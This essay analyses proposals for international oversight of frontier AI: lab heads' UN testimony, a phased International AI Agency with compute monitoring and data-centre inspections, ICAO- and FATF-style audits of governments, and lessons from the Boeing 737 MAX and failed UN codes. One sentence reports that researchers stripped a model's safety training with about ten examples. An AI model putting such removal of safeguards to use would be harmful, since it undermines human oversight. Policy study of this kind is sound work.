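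Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for the least. He wanted common standards for testing what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping humans in charge, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also asked for rapid incident reports and for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could warn each other. Altman said that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control, but he did not propose an international body to judge that case.

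Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for similar standards and for a system to notify governments of incidents that matter for global security. He also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he went further than Altman by asking for systems that states could use to evaluate frontier models and verify that others were keeping their commitments. This is a significant request from a developer because The Next Web had described independent verification as the demand that the industry most consistently resists. But the systems Amodei proposed could consist of national institutes sharing their results, without any international staff.

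Bengio's demands were the strictest. He wanted developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe before they train it and again before they deploy it. They would need liability insurance and a licence like the ones drug makers and nuclear plant operators need. They would also have to report all security incidents, using a definition that countries had agreed on. This is tougher than inspection in one respect, because developers have to show that a system is safe even if no inspector has found a problem. But governments usually issue such licences, and Bengio did not ask for an international agency to do it. He wanted international agreements to guarantee that developers use technical methods that make AI "safe by design".

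Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested making companies share full agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. This would give outsiders much of what they need after an incident like the one at his company, without anyone visiting a laboratory. It would help less with incidents the developer did not notice or kept quiet about.

### Belfield's International AI Agency, phase by phase

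Belfield supports inspectors but would introduce them last. His proposed International AI Agency would write safety standards, check whether states and companies meet them, and help more countries benefit from AI through research, training and access to computing power. The IAEA has a similar double role under its statute, which covers both spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy and guarding against military use. For a country with no frontier developer, help in benefiting from AI might be the main reason to join Belfield's agency.

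National law would come first. A developer planning a very large training run would have to notify its government and might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is safe enough. It would also report how its data centres were used and let outsiders test the model before release. Belfield set the threshold for extra scrutiny at 10²⁶ computing operations, because several governments had chosen a similar figure, and expected the rules to cover only five to ten companies. The agency would then grow in five phases.

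In the first, government bodies called national AI safety institutes would test the newest models for dangerous abilities. They would measure, for example, how much a model helps a malicious user build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Belfield expected the tests to start in 2025 with the generation that included OpenAI's GPT-5. The results would also help settle whether the agency is needed, since critics say governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons in the 1950s.

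The second phase would turn the institutes' international network into a working organisation. When Belfield wrote, ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form the network, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore, but not China. The institutes would share confidential information, such as the date on which a company plans to begin training, and test some models together. Once they agreed on the best way to run a test and each wrote it into its national rules, they would in effect have an international standard. Companies should like this, because they would otherwise have to meet the different requirements of a dozen institutes.

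In the third phase, governments would use the international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in 2023, to agree on which levels of risk are unacceptable and what must happen when a model reaches them. Belfield suggests a permanent secretariat that could check between summits whether companies had kept their promises.

Monitoring would begin in the fourth phase, mostly by reviewing documents. The monitors would check that each company had published its safety framework, then compare the framework with national law, other companies' policies and the institutes' findings. If a company had promised a certain level of cybersecurity for its most dangerous models, the monitors would try to establish whether it had kept that promise. The agency would also test remote monitoring, in which chips generate proof of how they have been used without revealing what they computed.

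Inspectors would not visit data centres until the fifth phase, when they would visit only the largest ones as a trial. They might be limited to checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield keeps the inspections this narrow to protect trade secrets. The American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing its trade secrets. Auditors might later run tests on site. The IAEA also interviews scientists and employees, but Belfield treats that level of access as a distant aspiration.

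The trial inspections would therefore reveal much less than the phrase "inspectors inside AI companies" suggests. An inspector who finds the monitoring equipment intact can trust the agency's data about how much computing a company did, but would not learn of an alarming test result that the company had left out of its report. Under this plan, the national institutes would have the best chance of catching that omission because they would have tested the model themselves, so the agency could be only as well informed as they are.

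Critics of the nuclear comparison also object that a model, unlike uranium, is software that anyone can copy. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and scarce chips. Many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. This is a good reply about training, but it does not cover later changes to a model, which inspectors of large data centres could miss entirely. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20.

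The reply also depends on the most capable models continuing to need the most computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or companies learned to spread training across many sites. A warning came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek, despite severe restrictions on the chips it could buy, released a model that rivalled leading proprietary systems at a fraction of the cost. A fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to build them with less computing power.

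### Would the inspectors arrive in time?

The IAEA was founded in 1957, but states did not agree on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, about thirteen years later by Belfield's count. On the same schedule, an AI agency founded in 2027 would not have its inspection rules until 2040. Belfield assumed that a new generation of frontier models would appear every one or two years, so developers would release at least six generations before the rules were agreed. He also relied on the gaps between generations to keep inspectors' work manageable, but developers now release models much more often.

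Belfield argues that an agency can do useful work long before it has full inspection powers. The IAEA's first safeguards, issued in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The agency extended them over time, and by 2024 it had 178 member states. An AI agency could begin with a few data centres in willing countries, and the first four phases of Belfield's plan need no inspection rights.

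This is a fair answer to the claim that nothing can happen for thirteen years. It is less reassuring to anyone who expects dangerous systems soon, because Belfield writes that building these institutions "may take years or decades". The signatories of the red-lines call wanted binding limits by the end of 2026, but governments had agreed on none when Türk spoke that September. If dangerous systems arrive within a few years, only the early phases could help, and national institutes would do most of the work in those phases.

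### Who would inspect whom

Belfield thinks China would probably not be a member. He expects hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger over American restrictions on chip exports, and Western fears of espionage to keep China out, leaving an agency made up mainly of American allies. That undermines one of the main reasons for having an international agency. Inspectors from allied countries could reassure Japan about an American laboratory, but they could not reassure the United States about Chinese laboratories or China about foreign ones.

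To give countries a reason to accept inspection, Belfield would add a treaty whose members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. He models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Belfield concedes that the chip treaty would draw a complaint many countries have made about the NPT, that it unfairly divides the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not. He thinks countries that buy many chips but have little AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent it.

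There is some evidence that the power to challenge inspectors' findings tends to lag behind the inspectors' own powers. A team at a hackathon on AI safety in the Global South coded 128 arms-control agreements from the database of the Alva Myrdal Centre, a Swedish institute that studies nuclear disarmament. For each agreement, they recorded the monitors' authority to see and inspect, the weight of the duties to report and comply, and the parties' power to challenge findings. Monitoring powers and duties rose almost together, but the power to challenge did not keep pace with either. Strong verification was also rare, because states had far more often chosen to talk and to declare what they had than to allow inspections.

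One member of the team fears that an IAEA for AI would repeat the pattern, giving most countries a seat and a complaints procedure while the few with the computing power decided what counted as compliance. Countries that feel cheated may also leave or never join. India, for example, rejected the NPT as discriminatory and built nuclear weapons.

The study was done quickly, and a count of mechanisms cannot show which countries bear the burden. The NPT looks almost mild by that count, but it required inspections of the states without nuclear weapons and largely exempted those that had them. For frontier AI, the burden would fall on different countries. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters and China has about 15%, according to figures that Gomes cites from the research group Epoch AI. If the most powerful countries admitted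 inspectors of frontier developers, the inspectors would therefore spend most of their time there.

Belfield defends his treaty on the grounds that the United States had already restricted chip exports when he wrote, so the treaty would at least offer excluded countries a way to regain access. A country that failed to comply could change its rules and ask for a new assessment. Leaving the treaty would also bring less security than leaving did in the nuclear case, as the critic on the hackathon team accepts. A country that builds its own bomb may be safer, but no country can protect itself from uncontrollable AI by building more of it.

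Some people in poorer countries welcome international monitoring rather than seeing it as an imposition. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for a multilateral body that would work somewhat like the IAEA. He wants it because he thinks checks built into computing hardware would allow models to circulate widely, including in countries that cannot afford to train their own.

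A treaty could also give companies and host states the right to reply to findings and appeal them, and let countries without a frontier developer request inspections. Combining strong inspection powers with broad membership would be harder. In the hackathon team's data, two-party agreements had the heaviest inspection, while agreements with many members had more consultation and weaker inspection powers. An agency broad enough for both China and the United States to trust might therefore have weak inspection powers. Belfield's smaller group of allies could probably agree on stronger powers, but China would have no reason to believe the inspectors' findings.

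## The case for auditing governments instead of companies

An international body could check whether governments properly supervise their AI companies, instead of inspecting the companies itself. Each host state would license its own developers, and foreign auditors would examine the state's laws and its regulator's staff and decisions. The auditors would not need to enter a laboratory, which removes one of the main objections to direct inspection. Governments already accept such audits of their civil aviation oversight and anti-money-laundering controls.

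Trager, Harack and colleagues applied the idea of auditing governments instead of companies to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They borrowed mainly from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering. Two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft.

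### How a state would earn a certificate

The design starts with national licensing. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power (the suggested threshold is 10²⁴ operations). Before training, it would have to tell its regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use, and either the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The developer itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules. Any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too. Its operator would have to account for the chips, report customers who train frontier models, and turn away unlicensed developers.

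The participating states would then set up an International AI Organization to agree on minimum standards and certify the states, rather than the companies or models, that meet them. It would check whether a state had written the standards into law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. It would probably also look at results, as the FATF does.

Certified states would refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified state at any point in the supply chain, and they could also stop selling that state advanced chips. For example, if a country let a developer train powerful models without a licence, certified states could ban the developer's models, as well as cars from a third country if the carmaker had used those models to write the cars' software.

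In the strictest version, a state must impose these bans to keep its own certificate. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally hurts the punisher too, so each government hopes that another will do it. Here the bans would apply by default, and governments would have to coordinate to avoid imposing them. Trager and colleagues concede that if a key market left, others might follow, and the system would either collapse or return to voluntary bans. They also argue that international trade law permits such bans under its exceptions for safety and national security, as long as the bans do not discriminate arbitrarily.

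The main reason given for keeping international staff away from the companies is secrecy. Thorough checks on a frontier model may require access to its algorithms and training methods, and a foreign inspector could take that knowledge home. States are widely believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Under certification, only the home regulator sees the sensitive material, acting as a "firewall" between the company and the international body. The drawback is that the international body knows at most what the regulator knows about a company. Small states that cannot afford a regulator could ask the international body to monitor their companies for them.

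### What others have made of the proposal

The export half of the plan has attracted interest because the United States and its allies control advanced chip production. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests a "club approach", crediting the idea to Trager and his co-authors. The club would work much like Belfield's chip treaty, except that a country would qualify by supervising the use of computing power.

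The standards are a harder problem. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, including Trager, warned a month earlier that AI changes so quickly that an international body would struggle to keep its standards up to date. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals up to early 2025 and found that they did not even agree on which models to regulate. The suggested thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousand-fold difference. The review also cited a 2024 statement by the UK's AI Security Institute that tests could not yet certify that a system was safe. It would give more power to national institutes, which would audit models together and could order a company to pause development.

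An auditor of governments can check whether the regulator receives the developer's test results, has staff who understand them, and can stop a release, even without a test that proves a model safe. But a state could pass that audit while approving dangerous models if nobody has agreed on which results should count as a failure.

Researchers have started to grade governments without waiting for an international body. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts states into tiers. For rules on AI agents, a state reaches the top tier if it has specific rules, limits on what agents may do, human oversight and traceable records, and if its regulators have taken action. A state with only a policy on agents gets a B. The grades for cross-border enforcement come from public searches, which can show that a government has signed a cooperation agreement but not whether its officials respond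 to requests from foreign regulators.

A common audit would also be difficult to design because governments regulate AI so differently. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions. South Korea has a comprehensive AI law, the United Kingdom relies on the regulators of each industry, and Japan and Singapore make heavy use of guidance to companies. An audit that required a statute would fail countries whose guidance works well. An auditor could accept guidance instead, but would then need other evidence that companies follow it.

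Audits of governments would also have a gap around national security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves defence out of its survey, partly because many of the rules are unpublished and outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. Trager and his co-authors also limit their plan to civilian AI. An audit could therefore miss some of the most important work of a developer that serves both the public and the military.

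### How ICAO audits a country's aviation oversight

ICAO's auditors examine the government, and look at airlines mainly as evidence of how well the government supervises them. The audit covers eight "critical elements", which ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* calls the building blocks of a state's oversight. Five concern what the state has set up: its aviation law, detailed regulations, aviation authority, qualified staff and the technical guidance they use. The other three concern how the authority issues licences, monitors licence holders and resolves safety problems. By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audits or related checks in 187 states, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic.

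ICAO turns the answers into a percentage score for each area, and anyone can use its *Safety Audit Results* to compare a country's scores with the world average. States took some time to accept this openness. AeroSafety World (2008), the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation, reported that all member states had agreed to publish their results, but a state could post as little as a one-page chart.

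The most serious result of an ICAO audit is a "significant safety concern", which ICAO issues when a state lets the holder of a licence or approval keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. The concern is about the government and does not necessarily mean that a particular airline or aircraft is unsafe.

ICAO cannot ground airlines, but countries can refuse to let foreign airlines in. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) independently assesses whether other countries meet ICAO's standards, and it can bar the airlines of a country that does not. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if the issuing country meets ICAO's minimum standards.

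Thailand felt the effects of an ICAO audit in 2015. Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* reports that the country met only 21 of the 100 criteria auditors inspected, with problems in the licensing and training of personnel. The Thai aviation department failed to fix the problems in time, and ICAO issued a significant safety concern. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's rating that December. Thailand replaced its regulator and made its airlines apply for their certificates again. ICAO lifted the concern in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until 2025.

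ICAO also helps states that fail its audits. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz officials on site until the officials had resolved the safety concern the audit found. This kind of help would matter for AI, since many governments have few people who could assess a frontier model.

It is less clear how many accidents the audits have prevented. Trager and his co-authors note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding treaty, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. But ICAO began the audits only in about 1999, and aircraft and training had improved greatly by then. Trager and his co-authors also point out that 52 governments negotiated the founding treaty in about a month. But governments then took 55 years to accept regular audits, which the AI proposal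 would need from the start.

### How the FATF's grey list costs countries money

The FATF, which the G7 created in 1989, checks whether governments have the laws and institutions to stop criminals from using the financial system. It has no power over banks and does not investigate them. The FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* describes these checks on governments as peer reviews in which the country under review bears the burden of proof.

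*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how the FATF evaluates a country. The FATF picks a team of about five legal, financial and law enforcement experts from other countries. The government sends them its laws and data, and they visit for about ten working days to see how the system works in practice. They then write a report and argue over it with the government for at least 27 weeks. The FATF's members meet to settle the final text, so neither the experts nor the government decides it alone.

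The FATF can place a country with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists, which it updates three times a year. The grey list names countries that have promised to fix their problems under closer monitoring, and the black list names those that have not cooperated or made enough progress. Under the current rules, a country has three years to fix its key weaknesses before it risks a public listing, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF's fifth round procedures introduce a risk based time sensitive evaluation*. For years a country could do well in evaluations by passing the right laws, but the latest ones give more weight to results.

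Grey-listing does not legally restrict any payment, but it can still be expensive. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated the cost using quarterly data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. A grey-listed country may attract less foreign money for other reasons, such as high American interest rates or a poor credit rating, so they had to control for these. They had 2,842 candidate variables, far too many for an ordinary regression, so they used double-selection lasso, a machine-learning method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find what predicts capital inflows and again to find what predicts grey-listing, then estimated the effect of listing while holding both sets of variables constant.

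Capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. Both inflows and GDP are quarterly, so a country that produces $10 billion a quarter would receive about $760 million less in each quarter around the listing. The estimate is rather fragile, because listings made up only 0.7% of the observations. With a window of just one quarter on either side of the announcement, the estimate fell to 4.8% of GDP.

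Lagarda and Verastegui used newer data, included richer countries, and found a much smaller effect. Inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, and countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list. Some earlier studies found little or no effect, so the true figure may well be closer to the lower estimates, though even these are large enough to worry a finance minister.

Banks cause much of this damage. Many use automated systems to rate each country's risk, and they update the ratings when the FATF publishes its list. Banks then check payments from listed countries more closely, and some stop dealing with those countries altogether. The FATF therefore does not need other governments to agree on a punishment each time.

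The pressure seems to change laws. Trager et al. cite FATF figures showing that 76% of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Nobody can reliably measure how much money criminals launder, so it is much harder to establish whether they launder less as a result.

### How much of this would work for AI

In aviation and finance, punishments mostly run in one direction. Thai airlines needed to fly to Japan much more than Japan needed Thai airlines, so Japan could restrict them at little cost. Lagarda and Verastegui found the same imbalance in finance, where capital inflows fell by about 2.5% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies but by only 1.2% in advanced ones.

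The states that most need auditing for frontier AI are the strongest. Even if the United States agreed to an audit and failed it, an import ban would require other countries to give up American models and any product made with them. A European government that did this would hurt its own software companies, hospitals and banks. Customs officers also could not tell which model had written a piece of software. The ban on chip exports would not threaten the United States either, because it controls much of the chip supply.

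AI also has no obvious equivalent of the banks that enforce the grey list. A bank avoids risky countries because its own regulator may fine it for handling criminal money. A company that uses a model from a poorly supervised developer usually faces no such penalty. Governments could create one by making cloud providers or large customers check where a model comes from, and insurers might charge more to cover models from uncertified states. Without such measures, the main effect of an AI grey list would be bad publicity for the listed countries.

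Certification looks more useful against countries that want to become hosts. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that if only one country supervises computing power, data centres and their customers may move to places with weaker rules. A government that hopes to attract them needs foreign chips and buyers, so it is in much the same position as Thailand. Certification could stop it from offering developers an escape from regulation if the United States and other chip-making countries enforced the export ban.

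### How the Boeing 737 MAX got past a respected regulator

The FAA has long been one of the world's most influential aviation regulators, and it grades other countries' regulators. ICAO had no significant safety concern about the United States when two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

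The FAA had delegated much of the work of approving the aircraft to Boeing's own employees, as American law allowed. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that the agency's oversight had been "grossly insufficient" and that Boeing had withheld crucial information. In one internal simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not give the FAA this result. In 2021, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

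Good auditors might have found that the FAA relied too heavily on Boeing. They could not have found the simulator test, because they would have been reading the FAA's files and the test was not in them. They also might not have been able to declare a significant safety concern, which applies when a state lets someone operate below the minimum requirements, because Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had met them.

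The FAA's files did contain an alarming estimate. After the first crash, its staff calculated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Auditors with access to the FAA's internal analysis could have challenged that decision, but only if they had happened to visit between the two crashes.

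Other national regulators provided the better safeguard. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash and the European Union a day later, while the FAA waited until 13 March, three days after the crash. None of them needed a finding from ICAO to act. The European regulator then did its own review and let the aircraft return about two months after the FAA did.

Frontier developers also do much of their own safety testing, so an AI regulator could easily end up in the FAA's position. Auditors could reduce that risk by picking a few models the regulator had approved and asking for the evidence behind each approval. If the regulator had only the company's summary, with no raw results and no tests it had rerun itself, the state should fail the audit however good its laws were. After the Medicare breach, auditors could have asked American officials when OpenAI told them about it and whether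 they had checked what the company said.

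## The case that international findings would be unenforceable

If foreign auditors gave the American AI regulator a failing grade, or an inspector discovered a test result that a company had hidden, somebody would still have to act on the finding. Sceptics expect that nobody with the power to act would want to.

Critics argue that an international body can inspect a developer only if the host state lets it. The host state gains money and power from the developer's success, so it will allow little inspection and impose even less punishment. The developer can outlast any investigation, and a finding without a penalty will not change its behavior. The body may even do harm, because a company that cooperates with a weak monitor will look safer than it is.

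### What the sceptics disagree about

People who doubt the UN's power over AI companies tend to make only part of this argument, and they want different things. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI developers and their host governments can slow the technology down, but she still thought the UN could protect everyone else's interests.

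Oweke doubts that the UN will make any material change soon, because its members have already settled what their AI bodies will do. The coming review of those bodies' mandates might let them start work on norms and principles. Anything beyond frank discussion would require convincing the United States and its allies to invest in the UN, which he called "an extremely uphill task". He does expect AI companies to engage more with the UN.

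Schüür would let national governments, regional bodies or even effective industry self-regulation do whatever they can handle, but she does not say that the UN would fail. Her example of a job for the UN is incident monitoring, which would save every country from building its own system.

OECD Watch's call for binding regulation is a criticism of voluntary standards, whether national or international, and not of the UN in particular.

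*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the UN as a leading force in AI governance. Its evidence includes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and a report from the UN human rights office that year, which called for a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. It also credits the UN with the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. This is a respectable record of writing standards and bringing governments together, but it does not answer the sceptics' objection about enforcement because none of it lets anyone examine a company.

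### How well each step of the argument holds up

The claim about access is the strongest. Without the backing of American law, a UN inspector would have no right to enter a laboratory in San Francisco. The American government could also refuse the inspector a visa or forbid the company to share technical information with foreigners. But a developer with customers around the world leaves evidence abroad in the records of its clients and victims, and the European Union can demand documents from developers that sell there. These sources help much more with released models than with those that a company uses only internally.

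A host state may not always protect its companies. In the 1970s, the United States proposed an international agreement against bribery by companies, although many of the largest multinationals were American. In 1977 it made bribing foreign officials a crime for American firms, which gave it good reason to want their competitors to face the same rule. The draft agreement reached the UN General Assembly in 1979, but the Assembly took no action because few other countries strongly supported it, according to *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations* (2014) by Sauvant, who worked on company questions at the UN for three decades. Governments later took up the idea at the OECD, whose anti-bribery convention came into force in 1999. If the United States imposed expensive safety rules on its own AI developers, it would have a similar reason to want international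 checks on Chinese ones, although the bribery agreement took about twenty years.

That delay supports the claim that developers can simply wait, since an NCP case takes about 29 months on average and a developer may release several models in that time. But international bodies can move faster when states give them a narrow task and a deadline. The World Health Organization's (WHO) regulations require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency, although governments do not always comply and the WHO cannot punish them. A similar deadline for reporting AI incidents would fit Schüür's proposal well, and a company could not get around it by waiting for its next model. Investigating the cause of an incident would still take months.

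Rules without penalties sometimes matter because governments copy them into law. In 1981, the WHO's member states adopted a voluntary code restricting the advertising of infant formula and other breast-milk substitutes. The United States cast the only vote against it. About three-quarters of countries have since put at least part of the code into national law, although companies continue to break it. Countries without a frontier developer could use an international AI standard in the same way to control how companies sell models to their citizens, but not how a company in another country trains those models. A finding about one company is also less useful to a legislator than a general rule, though a court or regulator may be able to use it as evidence.

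The fear that a weak monitor would make companies look better has some historical support. Sauvant writes that rich countries in the 1970s wanted a UN code partly to legitimise multinational companies, since a code supported by every country would have blunted worldwide criticism of them. In a master's thesis on the codes of that decade, Bofinger argues that rich governments and international organisations used them mainly to build their own legitimacy. An AI developer could similarly cite its cooperation with a UN monitor if a legislature were considering stricter rules.

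If customers and legislators ignore a monitoring body when it finds fault, though, they have little reason to feel reassured when it does not. A sceptic could reply that companies advertise praise and keep quiet about criticism, so more people hear the praise. The body could limit false reassurance by publishing a list of what it asked to see and what the company refused to show, and by never calling a company safe on the company's evidence alone.

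### The UN's failed code of conduct for multinational companies

The UN has tried before to write rules for powerful private companies. In the early 1970s, it emerged that the American telephone company ITT had interfered in Chilean politics. Chile's president, Salvador Allende, complained to the General Assembly in December 1972 about the "economic power, political influence and corrupting action" of such companies. In 1974, UN members created a Commission on Transnational Corporations, made up of government representatives. They also created the UN Centre on Transnational Corporations, which opened in November 1975, to do the Commission's research and administration.

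The Commission's highest priority was a code of conduct that would cover all relations between governments and multinational companies. It set up a working group in 1976 to write the code, and wanted every government to agree to it.

But the governments wanted different codes. Developing countries received a lot of foreign investment but made only about 2% of the world total in the early 1980s. They wanted international rules for companies, but no international limits on how they treated those companies. Rich countries, where most of the companies had their headquarters, wanted roughly the reverse. They cared mainly about how governments treated foreign investors, for example whether a government paid proper compensation when it nationalised a mine.

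The Soviet Union and its allies saw the talks largely as a chance to embarrass the West, according to Sauvant, and insisted that the code should not apply to their own state enterprises. Western governments refused to exempt them. The 1983 United Nations draft therefore still had rival definitions of "transnational corporation", all in square brackets because governments had not agreed on any of them. An AI agreement could run into the same problem if a government wanted to exempt developers that it owned or that worked for its military.

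The United Nations draft code would have given the UN little power over any particular company, even if it had been finished. It had chapters on what companies should disclose and on international arrangements for carrying it out. The Commission would have assessed progress mainly from reports by governments. It could have explained what a provision meant, but it was not supposed to judge the company whose behaviour had raised the question.

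The UN code of conduct for transnational corporations seemed close to agreement when the UN Centre on Transnational Corporations (1991) reported that the General Assembly saw "substantial understanding" on its contents and hoped to adopt it at its next session. In a report to the Commission the following year, the Centre (1992) was still describing a possible international framework for the 1990s. But consultations in 1992 ended without a consensus, and the UN abolished the Centre that year. IHRB's *Looking Back, Looking Ahead* (2016) dates the end of the negotiations to 1993, when governments were increasingly opening their economies to foreign investment.

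The governments with the most influence over the companies needed the code least. Rich countries already had the OECD guidelines and could protect their investors through bilateral treaties, of which there were 131 by 1980 and many more later. Developing countries became less interested in controlling foreign companies during the debt crisis of the 1980s, when they badly needed foreign money. Because the Commission wanted consensus, a few determined governments could hold up the whole text.

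Sauvant adds that governments had always talked more harshly about multinationals at the UN than they treated them at home. They could have restricted foreign investment without anyone else's agreement, but they kept letting it in. A government that calls for control of frontier AI while competing to attract data centres is in much the same position.

Countries are divided differently over AI than they were over multinationals in the 1970s, which somewhat weakens the sceptics' case. Most rich countries then had multinationals of their own to protect. Today most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and other rich countries, including Germany and Canada, have called for control of frontier models. Their markets are large, and a developer would not want to lose them.

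### What the Centre achieved with information

The Centre had more success in studying companies than in regulating them. It collected data on multinationals and their investments, and advised developing countries negotiating contracts with them. In 1985, it organised public hearings in New York on companies doing business in apartheid South Africa, and it later published lists of companies that had invested there or pulled out. Campaigners could use these lists, but companies left South Africa for many reasons, and it is hard to tell how much the UN's work contributed.

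Governments were less willing to let the UN decide what companies had to reveal. The Commission had begun work on international reporting standards, partly so that outsiders could compare a company's activities in different countries. But when governments created a permanent group of accounting experts in 1982, they only let it help make national standards more comparable, not set standards itself. A UN body that wanted AI developers to report test results in a common format might well meet the same resistance.

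The Centre's research outlasted the code. ECOSOC's *Activities of the former United Nations Centre on Transnational Corporations* (1992) lists reports on subjects such as investment trends and technology, and names the division that took over the work. UNCTAD's *The Social Responsibility of Transnational Corporations* (1999) records that the programme moved to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, in 1993. UNCTAD still publishes the annual *World Investment Report*, which the Centre began in 1991. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI could prove as durable for a similar reason: governments and companies have little to fear from a body that summarises what is already known.

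Narrower agreements also did better than the code. During the same years, governments agreed on principles for how multinationals should treat workers and on rules against anti-competitive practices. None of these texts required governments to settle every dispute about multinationals at once, which is a reason to start with something as limited as AI incident reports.

### The treaty talks on business and human rights

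The UN returned to the idea of binding rules in June 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Ecuador and South Africa proposed that the Human Rights Council start negotiating a treaty on multinational companies and human rights. The Council agreed by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. China voted for the proposal, and the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France and Germany voted against it.

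The treaty's draft articles cover victims' rights, the prevention of harm, legal liability and which courts can hear a case, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *11th session of the UN Intergovernmental Working Group*. Much of the treaty's practical value would come from making it easier to sue. Global Policy Forum's *From the Limbu v Dyson case to global rule-making* gives the example of Zambian villagers who sued the mining company Vedanta over damage from a copper mine. The two sides argued for years about whether an English court could hear the claim, until the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that one could.

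A treaty that settled such questions in advance could help someone in Kenya or Barbados harmed by an American company's AI agent. A court can order a company to produce internal documents, which no UN monitor can do today. But the treaty would bind American courts only if the United States joined it.

The draft treaty's 2023 text, which the chair of the talks has since been revising, provides for a committee of experts that would read governments' reports on how they were carrying out the treaty and recommend improvements. The committee could ask a member government how it supervised its AI developers, but it could not examine a developer or require one to answer questions. It would have even less power than ICAO's auditors, who visit the countries they assess.

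Some campaigners want an international court for companies as well. The idea is gaining ground in Geneva, according to *Un tribunal pour les multinationales* (Huruy, 2026). Cuba and Palestine supported it at the latest negotiating session, which ended on 16 October 2026, and the campaign behind the proposal reported that other delegations were interested. But the states did not agree to create a court or adopt a treaty. They unanimously approved a new draft, three rounds of consultations and another session in October 2027 (Rusca, 2026, *¡Jaque mate! La larga marcha contra la impunidad de las transnacionales*), by which time the process will be more than thirteen years old.

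Only 63 states, about a third of the UN's members, took part in the 2025 session, according to *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025) by CIDSE, a network of Catholic development organisations that supports the treaty. Before the 2026 session, CIDSE (2026) asked negotiators to put "substance over speed" and called the European Union's engagement crucial. This is reasonable advice for a treaty that may last for decades, but following it would not produce a monitor in time for the next few generations of AI models.

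Campaigners also worry about companies' influence on the text. A campaigner quoted by Friends of the Earth Europe called the presence of two international business associations at the talks "an obscene conflict of interest". The human rights federation FIDH complained that the draft overemphasized the good that businesses may do, according to ESCR-Net's *UN treaty on business and human rights* (2026). Negotiators of an AI agreement would find it harder to exclude companies from the talks, since the companies have much of the technical knowledge.

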